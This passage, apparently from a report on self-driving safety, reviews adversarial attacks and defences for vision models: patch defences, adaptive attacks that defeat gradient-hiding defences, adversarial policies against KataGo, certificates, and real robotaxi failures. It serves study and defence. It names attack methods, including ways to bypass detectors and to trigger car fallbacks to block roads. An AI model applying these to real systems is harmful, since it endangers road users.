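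Other training strategies improved on plain adversarial training without a larger network. PixMix blends training images with other pictures to make them much more varied. Adding it to L∞ training on CIFAR-10 raised average accuracy under the unforeseen attacks from 37.3% to 45.1% and slightly raised accuracy on unaltered images. On a smaller version of ImageNet-UA, training against changes that a person would judge small, instead of changes with a fixed limit per pixel, raised the average from 22.6% to 26.2%. Adding the variation penalty from Dai and colleagues brought it to 29.5%.

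Kaufmann and colleagues report a much larger gain, from 21.4% to 51.1%, for a method that learns which noise to add during training. But in the same paper, ordinary adversarial training of what appears to be the same kind of network scores between 41.5% and 45.8%, so the true gain may be closer to five or ten points than to thirty.

DINOv2 averages 27.7% accuracy under unforeseen attacks, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50, so larger models and more data have narrowed the gap considerably. But DINOv2 still loses about two-thirds of its accuracy under attack, and its accuracy falls to 14.2% against the most effective of the eight attacks. The models in the table date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

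### Patches that hide pedestrians

All the experiments described so far used classifiers, but a car relies on detectors, and an attacker is more likely to use a printed patch than a faint change to every pixel. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents the first benchmark that tests many patch defences under the same conditions. It covers 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors, with 94 types of patch on 94,000 images. The main task is detecting people who have a patch on them. The images are ordinary photographs, not recordings from a car.

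The benchmark measures average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the people and reports fewer who aren't there. Patches meant to hide people reduced the score to an average of 30.7 across the undefended detectors. Three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, each raised that average to about 76, but their lowest scores for any one combination of detector and attack were 55.8, 41.0 and 46.9, respectively.

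PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 400 metres. NutNet takes about 70 milliseconds, during which the car would travel roughly one metre. In tests with printed patches, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image.

Zheng and colleagues retrained three of the defences on part of their new collection and left out two types of patch, one from an "invisibility cloak" attack and one designed for T-shirts. The first column of results shows the average score for five types that were in the collection.

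| Defence | Five types in the new training data, before and after | Cloak patch, never in training | T-shirt patch, never in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0 → 73.9 | 4.2 → 71.3 | 34.3 → 64.5 |
| Adyolo | 67.6 → 74.2 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 → 85.6 | 52.2 → 73.2 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

More varied training helped every defence against both omitted patches. SAC improved greatly on the cloak patch and did almost as well on it as on the types it had trained on, which is good evidence that a defence can learn something general about patches. But Adyolo still failed badly on the cloak patch, and NAPGuard scored about 12 to 15 points lower on the omitted patches than on the others. Some of that difference could be because the omitted patches are stronger. Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.1 points, but the average would be 12.5 without SAC's result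 on the cloak patch.

Some patches look like ordinary pictures, such as a picture of a dog, and the study concludes that these are particularly hard to defend against. The evidence for this is mixed. SAC almost completely failed to locate them, and most defences improved detection only slightly. But the defences also had much less room to improve detection, because undefended detectors still scored 71 to 73 under these patches, compared with 34 to 44 under three more conspicuous types. With NutNet or PAD, detectors found people at least as well under the natural-looking patches as under the conspicuous ones.

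Zheng and colleagues found that natural-looking patches differ from conspicuous ones, and from each other, more in their overall statistics than in their fine detail. Researchers had assumed that natural-looking patches escape detection because their fine detail blends in with the surroundings, but the two kinds of patch differ little in that respect. Because of the difference in overall statistics, a defence trained mainly on conspicuous patches has seen few examples like the natural-looking ones. The retraining results support this explanation. NAPGuard's score against one natural-looking patch rose from 71.4 to 85.7 once its training data included similar patches, while its score against a conspicuous one rose only from 83.6 to 86.3.

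The patches left out of training were still fairly similar to the ones used in it, because they were also printed patterns that hide a person. Attacks on self-driving systems can differ much more. NAPGuard and NutNet, two of the three best defences in the pedestrian benchmark, did poorly in the traffic-sign tests by Ma and colleagues, probably because the pictures in those tests look natural and imitate an object instead of hiding one.

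Retraining on such pictures might help, as it did with patches on people, but many attacks on driving, such as projected pedestrians and false laser echoes, don't use a patch. The bound from Dai and colleagues offers little reassurance about these attacks, because nobody has shown that a network's steadiness under printed patches limits its response to them.

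## Attackers who adapt to the defence, and what certificates guarantee

A defence can recognise a type of patch it has never seen and still fail against an attacker who knows how the defence works. SAC, from the pedestrian benchmark, coped with the unseen cloak patch after retraining, but Zheng and colleagues easily bypassed it when they tailored patches to each defence.

An adaptive attack, unlike an unforeseen one, can be of a type that the designers know well. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker must act after the designers have fixed every detail of the defence. The attacker then uses knowledge of those details and is restricted only by the threat model. More varied training helps against unforeseen attacks, but an adaptive attacker searches for whatever errors remain after training.

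### Detectors that the attacker knew about

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods from seven papers for detecting adversarial images. One method adds an eleventh answer, "adversarial", to a network that recognises the ten handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who did know treated "adversarial" as one more answer to avoid and succeeded every time, with changes to the image only about 10% larger than those needed against the unprotected network.

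Another detector was a separate network. Carlini and Wagner combined its score with the classifier's scores in a single function and followed that function's gradient, which again worked every time. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple images such as digits. Attackers who lacked a detector's parameters could train a similar detector, craft an attack against it, and transfer that attack to the original.

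Using several detectors at once may not help much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combining weak defences gave little more protection than each one gave alone.

### Hiding the gradient without removing the error

Some defences seem strong only because they give the attacker no useful gradient. Rounding is a simple example. In the 10,000-pixel model described earlier, an attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.02 lowers the stop-sign score by 2.0. Suppose the designer rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth before the model receives it. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears after rounding, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow.

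The error is still there. A shift of 0.02 pushes about a fifth of the pixels across a rounding boundary, and each of those 2,000 pixels then changes by a full 0.1. The score falls by about

2,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 2.0,

as much as it did without the defence. To find the right direction, the attacker runs the defended model as usual but computes the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation.

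A defence can also hide the gradient in two other ways. If it alters the image at random, the gradient differs on every run, so the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, the same method used to make attacks that survive a moving camera. If it passes the image through a very long chain of calculations, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow uncontrollably, so the attacker rewrites the problem to avoid the chain.

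Researchers can often detect a hidden gradient from results that would otherwise make no sense:

- A single gradient step works better than many small ones.
- A transfer attack works better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger allowed change doesn't make the attack more successful.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change, when the attacker could simply replace the whole image.

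Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven hid their gradients, and the team defeated six of those completely and the other partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed accuracy of 80% under attack on CIFAR-10. Its designers had already found that a transfer attack cut accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign. The new attack cut it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The encoding had weakened the attacks used in training, so the network never learned to resist strong ones.

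The two defences that didn't hide their gradients both used adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up. Adversarial training therefore offers real protection within its threat model, though the better of the two was right only 47% of the time under attack.

### When designers test adaptively themselves

By 2020, designers were testing nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks before publication. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen of these defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and reduced the accuracy of each well below the claimed figure.

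The defence k-Winners-Take-All deliberately hides the gradient. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many of them on or off and make the loss jump. With adversarial training, its claimed accuracy was 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope by averaging over 20,000 random changes at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

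Another defence adds noise to an image and checks how much the network's scores change, on the assumption that adversarial images are less stable than ordinary ones. Its claimed detection rate was 71.4%. To evade it, the team chose an ordinary image of a different class and altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of the ordinary one. When they also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell to zero.

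Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had defeated an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences, so a company can't rely on a standard test. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all thirteen doesn't show what proportion of defences in general would fail. They accept that some of the techniques may have merit.

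### Recent tests on patches and driving software

Some checks for hidden gradients are now routine. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raised the number of attack steps from 10 to 500, and its method stayed ahead of the others while two older methods deteriorated sharply. Extra steps can expose a weak gradient, but they wouldn't help in the rounding example, where the gradient is zero and the attack can't move however many steps it takes.

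Designers still propose defences that mislead the attacker's search. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes one against attackers who see only a model's scores. The defence shifts the scores consistently, so attackers can't cancel the shift by averaging. It did better than two rival defences against the stronger of two adaptive attacks. Tests against two attacks are weak evidence of robustness, given what happened to the thirteen earlier defences, and a transfer attack doesn't need the target's scores.

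Among the patch defences that Zheng and colleagues tested, PAD was largely unaffected by adaptive attacks. It looks for properties that patches generally need to work, so an attacker who removes those properties also weakens the patch. This is a better reason to trust a defence than the fact that it hides its gradients, but PAD is far too slow for a moving car. DIFFender, which uses a randomised image generator, resisted adaptive attacks better than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues think this is because randomness makes the attack harder to compute, but attackers have overcome this kind of protection before by averaging over the randomness.

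*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes eight generations of attack and defence on Autoware in the CARLA simulator. New attacks defeated earlier defences, countermeasures recovered some of the losses, and in the fifth and sixth generations the attackers began to target the new defence itself. The experiment was a single run on a clear 60-metre route, so it illustrates the process but doesn't measure how often either side wins. The LiDAR attack designed to get around pulse fingerprinting is stronger evidence because it worked on real sensors.

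### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go allows a longer test of the same process. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary, a program that played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only how to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its parameters.

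The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often rated its chance of winning above 99% until just before the capture. KataGo plays better with more visits, which are roughly the positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where the researchers estimate it is already much stronger than the best human players, KataGo lost 95.7% of games against the adversary. At ten million visits, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

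The adversary loses to amateur Go players. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against the new version, but after further training it won 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences:

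| Defended program | New adversary's win rate | KataGo-style visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 91%, by a new trick without a ring | 512 |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65%, by a ring | 4,096 |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 56%, by a ring | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81%, by a ring | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42%, by a ring | 65,536 |
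| Different network design, a vision transformer | 78%, by a ring | 65,536 |

In the nine-round defence, the program and an adversary took turns training against each other. The final program lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The two adversaries in the table that beat it were ones it had not trained against. One won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder. The other, which won 42% at the highest setting, needed about a quarter of the computing used for the program.

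The vision transformer was a test of whether the weakness came from the type of network Go programs usually use. It evidently didn't, although *Adversarial policies in Go* rates this program just short of superhuman. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is responsible, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never meet a strategy that exposes its blind spot. *Beyond the Board*, by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits.

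A Go program should in some ways be easier to defend than a self-driving car. The attacker can make only legal moves, the program is far better than any human on average, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources. But a Go attacker can also play endless practice games against an exact copy of the program and carry out each move perfectly. Someone attacking a robotaxi would have much less access, and dirt, distance and changing light would interfere with the attack. A car can also slow down when its sensors give conflicting readings, whereas a Go program has to keep playing. We therefore can't infer from the win rates how often an attack on a car would succeed. They are good evidence, though, that a system that beats every known adversary may still lose to a new one.

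### Certificates from noisy copies

A certificate avoids this cycle, because it covers every change within a stated limit, whoever designs it and however much they know. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that works with almost any image classifier. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. If p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer, no change to the image shorter than the following radius can alter the result:

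radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

This is the flat-boundary formula from the discussion of noise, with 1 − p as the error rate and the same measure of length. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

For a single network, the formula gave only an estimate because there could be thin spikes of errors. A vote over noisy copies of the input removes that problem, since few of the copies fall inside a thin spike.

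Changing the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case, the boundary is flat and the cloud moves straight towards it, so the share of copies that keep the original answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, at least 63% of copies still get that answer after a change of length 1.0. The worst-case share falls to one half at 1.16, where the guarantee ends.

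The software estimates p from a sample, so the certificate holds with high confidence, not certainty. By the rule of three, 300 copies that all get the same answer establish a p of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. Larger radii need far more copies. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 1.0 would require about 95,000 copies, all in agreement. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that ordinary smoothing with that σ certified 69.0% of images of handwritten digits at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.0.

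Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. Newer systems, such as the one in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), remove the noise with an image generator before applying a large pretrained classifier. This adds computation for each noisy copy.

A sticker is far outside these limits. A colour sticker of 50 × 50 pixels can change 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 values by up to 1 each, so the change can have a length of √7,500, or about 87. The certificate in the example covers only changes of length up to 1.16, so it doesn't cover turning one pixel from black to white, which has a length of √3, or about 1.73.

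### A certified answer can be wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate guarantees only that small changes to the input won't change the answer, which may already be wrong. If a sticker has made a car read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the software might certify "speed limit", and small further changes then wouldn't correct the mistake. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, and that rotating an image usually changes it by more than the certified limit.

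They conclude that certificates may currently offer "more security theater than actual security". That criticism is fair if a company presents a certificate as proof that an image is genuine, but it is too harsh on certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model both labels correctly and certifies. Engineers know the true labels of test images, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the limit. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the harder problem of certifying images that already carry a patch.

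### Masks against patches

*PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a certificate designed for stickers. It limits the size of the patch but allows any pattern in any position. The defence uses a set of masks, blank squares placed so that at least one of them completely covers the patch wherever it is:

1. The software classifies the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it reports that answer.
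2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every other mask to it in turn.
3. If all of these two-mask images give the same minority answer, it reports that answer. Otherwise it reports the majority answer from the first step.

Engineers can certify a clean test image by checking that the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, one mask hides it completely, which makes the masked image identical to the clean image under the same mask. The correct answer therefore appears in the first step and stays the same under every second mask. A wrong minority answer is rejected because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct answer. The software reports the correct label whatever the patch looks like.

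The masks have to be larger than the patch. *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the rule as

mask width ≥ patch width + step − 1,

where the step is the distance between neighbouring masks. On an image 224 pixels wide, a patch covering 2.4% of the area is about 35 pixels wide. With a step of 32, the masks must be 66 pixels wide, and 36 of them cover every position. Each hides about 9% of the image, so a pair can hide 17%. Certification requires 36 single masks and 630 pairs, or 666 classifications.

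*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested a defence on German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. The original method certified only 1.7% of images with one network and 4.8% with another, because the networks often misread masked signs. Training them on masked signs raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and the defence lowered accuracy on clean signs by at most 2.4 percentage points. The researchers used 2,000 test images, trained each network once and tried only digital patches.

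A car on the road wouldn't need all 666 classifications, because it only has to produce an answer. When all masks give the same answer, 36 classifications are enough. If each took 2 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h would travel 1 metre during those 36 and 18 metres during all 666.

The proof may not hold for a patch larger than the defence assumes, because a single mask may not cover it. An attacker can choose the size freely. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), for example, describes an attack that adjusts the size and position of the patch for each image. Designers can assume a larger patch, but the masks must then be larger too, and they hide more of the sign. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that certified accuracy under one established approach falls significantly as the patch grows.

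A second patch has a similar effect, since a mask that covers one may leave the other visible. The stop sign that Eykholt and colleagues attacked in 2018 carried several separate stickers. The designer could use pairs of masks in the first step and add further pairs in the second. With the same 36 masks, certification would then require classifying the image under every combination of up to four masks. That is 66,711 classifications, about 100 times as many.

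The traffic-sign certificate also covers only images already cropped to the sign, so an attacker might still hide the sign from the detector. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends masking to images with several labels, which are closer to street scenes, but it still doesn't establish where each object is or whether the car will brake.

A patch certificate holds, within its limits, against patterns nobody has invented yet and against attackers who have read the proof. Testing against known attacks can't guarantee this. The certificate doesn't cover a poster over the whole sign, a scratched lens or a false LiDAR echo, even if the attack is old and simple.

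## Unfamiliar situations without an attacker

In May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction. Nobody had tampered with the cones, so a defence against adversarial inputs would not have helped. Failures of this kind have killed a pedestrian, delayed an ambulance and led to several recalls. In some of them, the car had correctly detected the hazard.

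### Why rare situations cause errors

A network learns patterns that lower its training loss, including some that don't hold on every road. If nearly all the pedestrians in its training images are on crosswalks, it may rely partly on the painted stripes to detect them, and then miss someone who crosses elsewhere. The sign detectors that Ma and colleagues fooled similarly relied on shape and colour.

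A network can also be confident about things it has never seen. Classifiers usually turn their raw scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes).

A classification network's probabilities always add up to 100%, even if the object belongs to none of its classes. Suppose a network gives an object scores of 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for vehicle. The probability of a pedestrian is then 94%. If a more unusual object doubles all three scores, that probability rises to 99.7%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that, for a common type of network, scaling up almost any input far enough pushes the confidence towards 100%.

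Situations that are individually rare can be common in total. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It then meets a rare situation of some kind every 1,000 miles, and a fleet that drives half a million miles a day meets 500 a day. A million miles of training data would include any given kind with a probability of 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. Even if engineers fixed every failure in those data, about 90% of the fleet's rare encounters would involve kinds missing from the data. The network could still handle some of these encounters if it can generalise from one kind to another.

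These situations vary even within one city. Audacy, a US radio company, reports that federal investigators in Austin are reviewing cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, driving past lowered railway crossing arms and going the wrong way on a university campus.

*WOD-E2E* (2025) is a public benchmark of rare situations, which make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. It contains 4,021 Waymo driving recordings, about 12 hours in total. A model has to plan the next five seconds, and its score depends on how human raters judged several possible paths, on a scale up to 10. *Poutine* (2025), a vision-language model, won that year's competition with 7.99. An earlier version scored 8.12 on a separate part of the data, almost as high as the path the human driver had taken. These scores are good evidence that models can handle many unusual scenes. But the model's output doesn't steer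 a car in this test, so the test can't measure how small errors accumulate, and the average score can be high even if a few plans are dangerous.

### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It first classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, but never correctly predicted her path. There was no crosswalk at that point, and Fortune (2019) quotes the board's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

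Each new label also reset her tracking history, according to *Blind Spot*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the crash. Without that history, the software could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. The 2025 survey of sensor attacks described a similar effect, in which a brief change of label made a tracker stop tracking a car and start again.

The car was travelling at 45 mph and was roughly 100 metres away when it detected her. Hard braking at 6 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 34 metres. But the software did not identify an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when doing so could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the human operator to take over. The operator was looking down until about a second before impact, while her phone streamed a television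 show.

Even at that stage, braking would probably have made a large difference. *Blind Spot* gives the car's speed 1.2 seconds before impact as 40 mph. Braking hard from then on would have reduced the speed at which the car hit her from 39 mph to about 18 mph, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

Classification and prediction failed first, and the braking rule and the lack of effective supervision then left nothing else to prevent the crash. Uber changed its software, put a second operator in its test cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That claim covers only one crash, so it doesn't show how the software would respond to another unfamiliar sight, such as a person pushing a wheelbarrow. The city made an even more specific change, replacing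 a decorative brick path on the median, which looked like a walkway, with rocks.

### Stopped school buses

School buses are common in American cities, and drivers generally have to stop when one has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Starting in September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus but then drove on too early.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains the cause. Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software could wrongly determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and move the car to clear the path. The software had detected the bus correctly, but a wrong prediction triggered a rule that was reasonable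 in other situations.

Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. In November 2025 it updated all the affected cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 cars.

The update removed that cause, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The prediction software wasn't the apparent cause this time, because the car had stopped and sent the right question. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

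The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six. Most of them came after the 2025 update, and the regulator is investigating whether that update was adequate. Waymo says it has since made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The first update therefore fixed one case, though later changes may have come closer to fixing the whole class of cases.

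### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant first. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for a response.

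San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. At least three directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

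The system had to deal with thousands of dark traffic lights at once, rather than the familiar case of a single one. Perception worked, and the main failure was in operations. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. If all 70 were working and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute. If 1,500 cars requested help at once, the last would wait nearly 11 minutes and might need help again at the next junction.

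Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. It also changed how it prioritises problems and said it had improved staffing for major incidents. But at the hearing it declined to say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. The software change should help in the next power cut, but it would help less if an earthquake or a large public event caused a similar surge.

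### More than 100 cars stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The police reported no injuries and gave only a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause.

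*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety response that stopped them where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The explanation is plausible, and one passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault. But Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its repairs by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

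Some service resumed in August, mainly in outlying districts, where simpler traffic reduces the harm another mass stop could cause. The resumption doesn't show that Baidu has fixed the fault. If the commentary is right, the failure was in the fallback's design, because each car could apparently still drive well enough to reach a safer place.

### Floodwater and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The error was in the planning software, since the perception system had already identified the danger.

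That same day, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain of its 3,791 driverless cars by changing their maps and restricting driving when and where a fast road was likely to flood. In May it was still working on a permanent remedy. The restriction covers more than the original road, but it depends on predicting where water will be. A car could still face the same decision if a water main burst on a dry day.

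Failures in freeway construction zones involved both perception and planning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into construction zones. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

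In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise such zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when a car might be in one. The recall covered 3,871 cars, and freeway service began to resume on 25 June. The April measures evidently did not cover the situation in May, and California's freeway ban in November suggests that the June update did not cover all situations of this kind either.

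### Natural failures and attacks

Floods and power cuts happen by chance, whereas an attacker searches for situations the software handles badly and repeats them. Public recall reports may shorten that search because they describe what went wrong.

Fixing failures that occur without an attacker also removes some opportunities for attackers. If a car no longer moves off too early after stopping for a school bus, an attacker can't exploit that mistake but can look for another.

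Making a network more robust to attack can also make it less robust to natural changes. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) found that adversarial training reduced a network's accuracy on foggy images from about 86% to 55%. The training had made the network less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog alters. Conversely, the ConvNeXt-V2-large network described earlier did well on ordinary photographs but failed completely under a standard attack. A company therefore needs separate evidence for each kind of robustness.

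### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A car could respond more cautiously if it could tell that an input was out of distribution. An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. One method, from Liu and colleagues' *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), uses the classifier's raw scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. Written so that a higher value means a more familiar input, it is

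familiarity = log(sum of e^(zᵢ) over all classes).

The scores 4, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give a familiarity of 4.07. Suppose another object gets scores of 1, −2 and −3. The differences between the scores are the same, so softmax again gives a 94% probability of a pedestrian, but the familiarity is only 1.07. With a threshold of 3, the detector would accept the first object and flag the second.

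Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass. Liu and colleagues did this with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images from six other collections. A detector based on softmax probabilities wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images on average, and the new score reduced this to 33%.

Rejecting 5% of familiar images would be unworkable in a car. At ten images a second, it would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. Even with one false alarm per 10,000 images, a fleet of 3,000 cars would have 180 a minute. If each took a remote assistant 30 seconds to dismiss, the company would need 90 assistants just for false alarms. A looser threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar objects. Waiting for several consecutive alarms would also help, but would slow the response.

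The method can miss an unfamiliar object that shares enough features with a familiar class to get high scores. An attacker who knows how the detector works can include its score when calculating the attack, as Carlini and Wagner did with detectors of adversarial images. The method also scores an image's appearance, so it may not flag a stopped school bus, which looks much like any other school bus. In the flood and the power cut, the cars had already detected the unusual condition, so an alarm would have added little and the cars needed a better response.

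### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

A fallback is what a car does when it can't continue normally. Slowing down is the mildest fallback and gives the system more time to interpret the scene. Halving the speed also cuts the braking distance to a quarter. But slowing down doesn't help if the car should not enter the road at all, as in the flood. A slow car on a freeway may also cause a rear-end collision.

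If the trip can't continue, the car should reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A parking space or a wide shoulder is usually suitable. Stopping in the middle lane of a ring road does little to reduce the risk, and stopping at a junction may block an ambulance.

Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard for such stops. He would count a car that awaits remote help as Level 4 only if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition in the meantime. This would rule out leaving a car in a travel lane until somebody answers. The demand is reasonable, although a car in heavy traffic may have no safer place within reach.

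Remote assistants usually advise the car rather than steer it, so a short delay doesn't affect its control. But there can be too few of them, as in San Francisco, they can give a wrong answer, as in Austin, or a lost connection can make them unreachable. More staff would help only with the first problem. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft Chinese standard completed in June 2026 requires the car's own software to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote help. A narrower California law requires operators of driverless cars, from July 2026, to let emergency crews reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

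Attackers can exploit fallbacks too. Anything that reliably makes a car stop, such as a phantom obstacle or a traffic cone on its bonnet, can be used to block a road. An attacker who made many cars request help at once could create a backlog that delayed cars elsewhere, and one who interrupted their connection might leave them without help. Making a car stop more readily protects it against unfamiliar hazards but also makes such attacks easier. The ability to move out of traffic without help is a better defence against both.

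### Known and unknown scenarios

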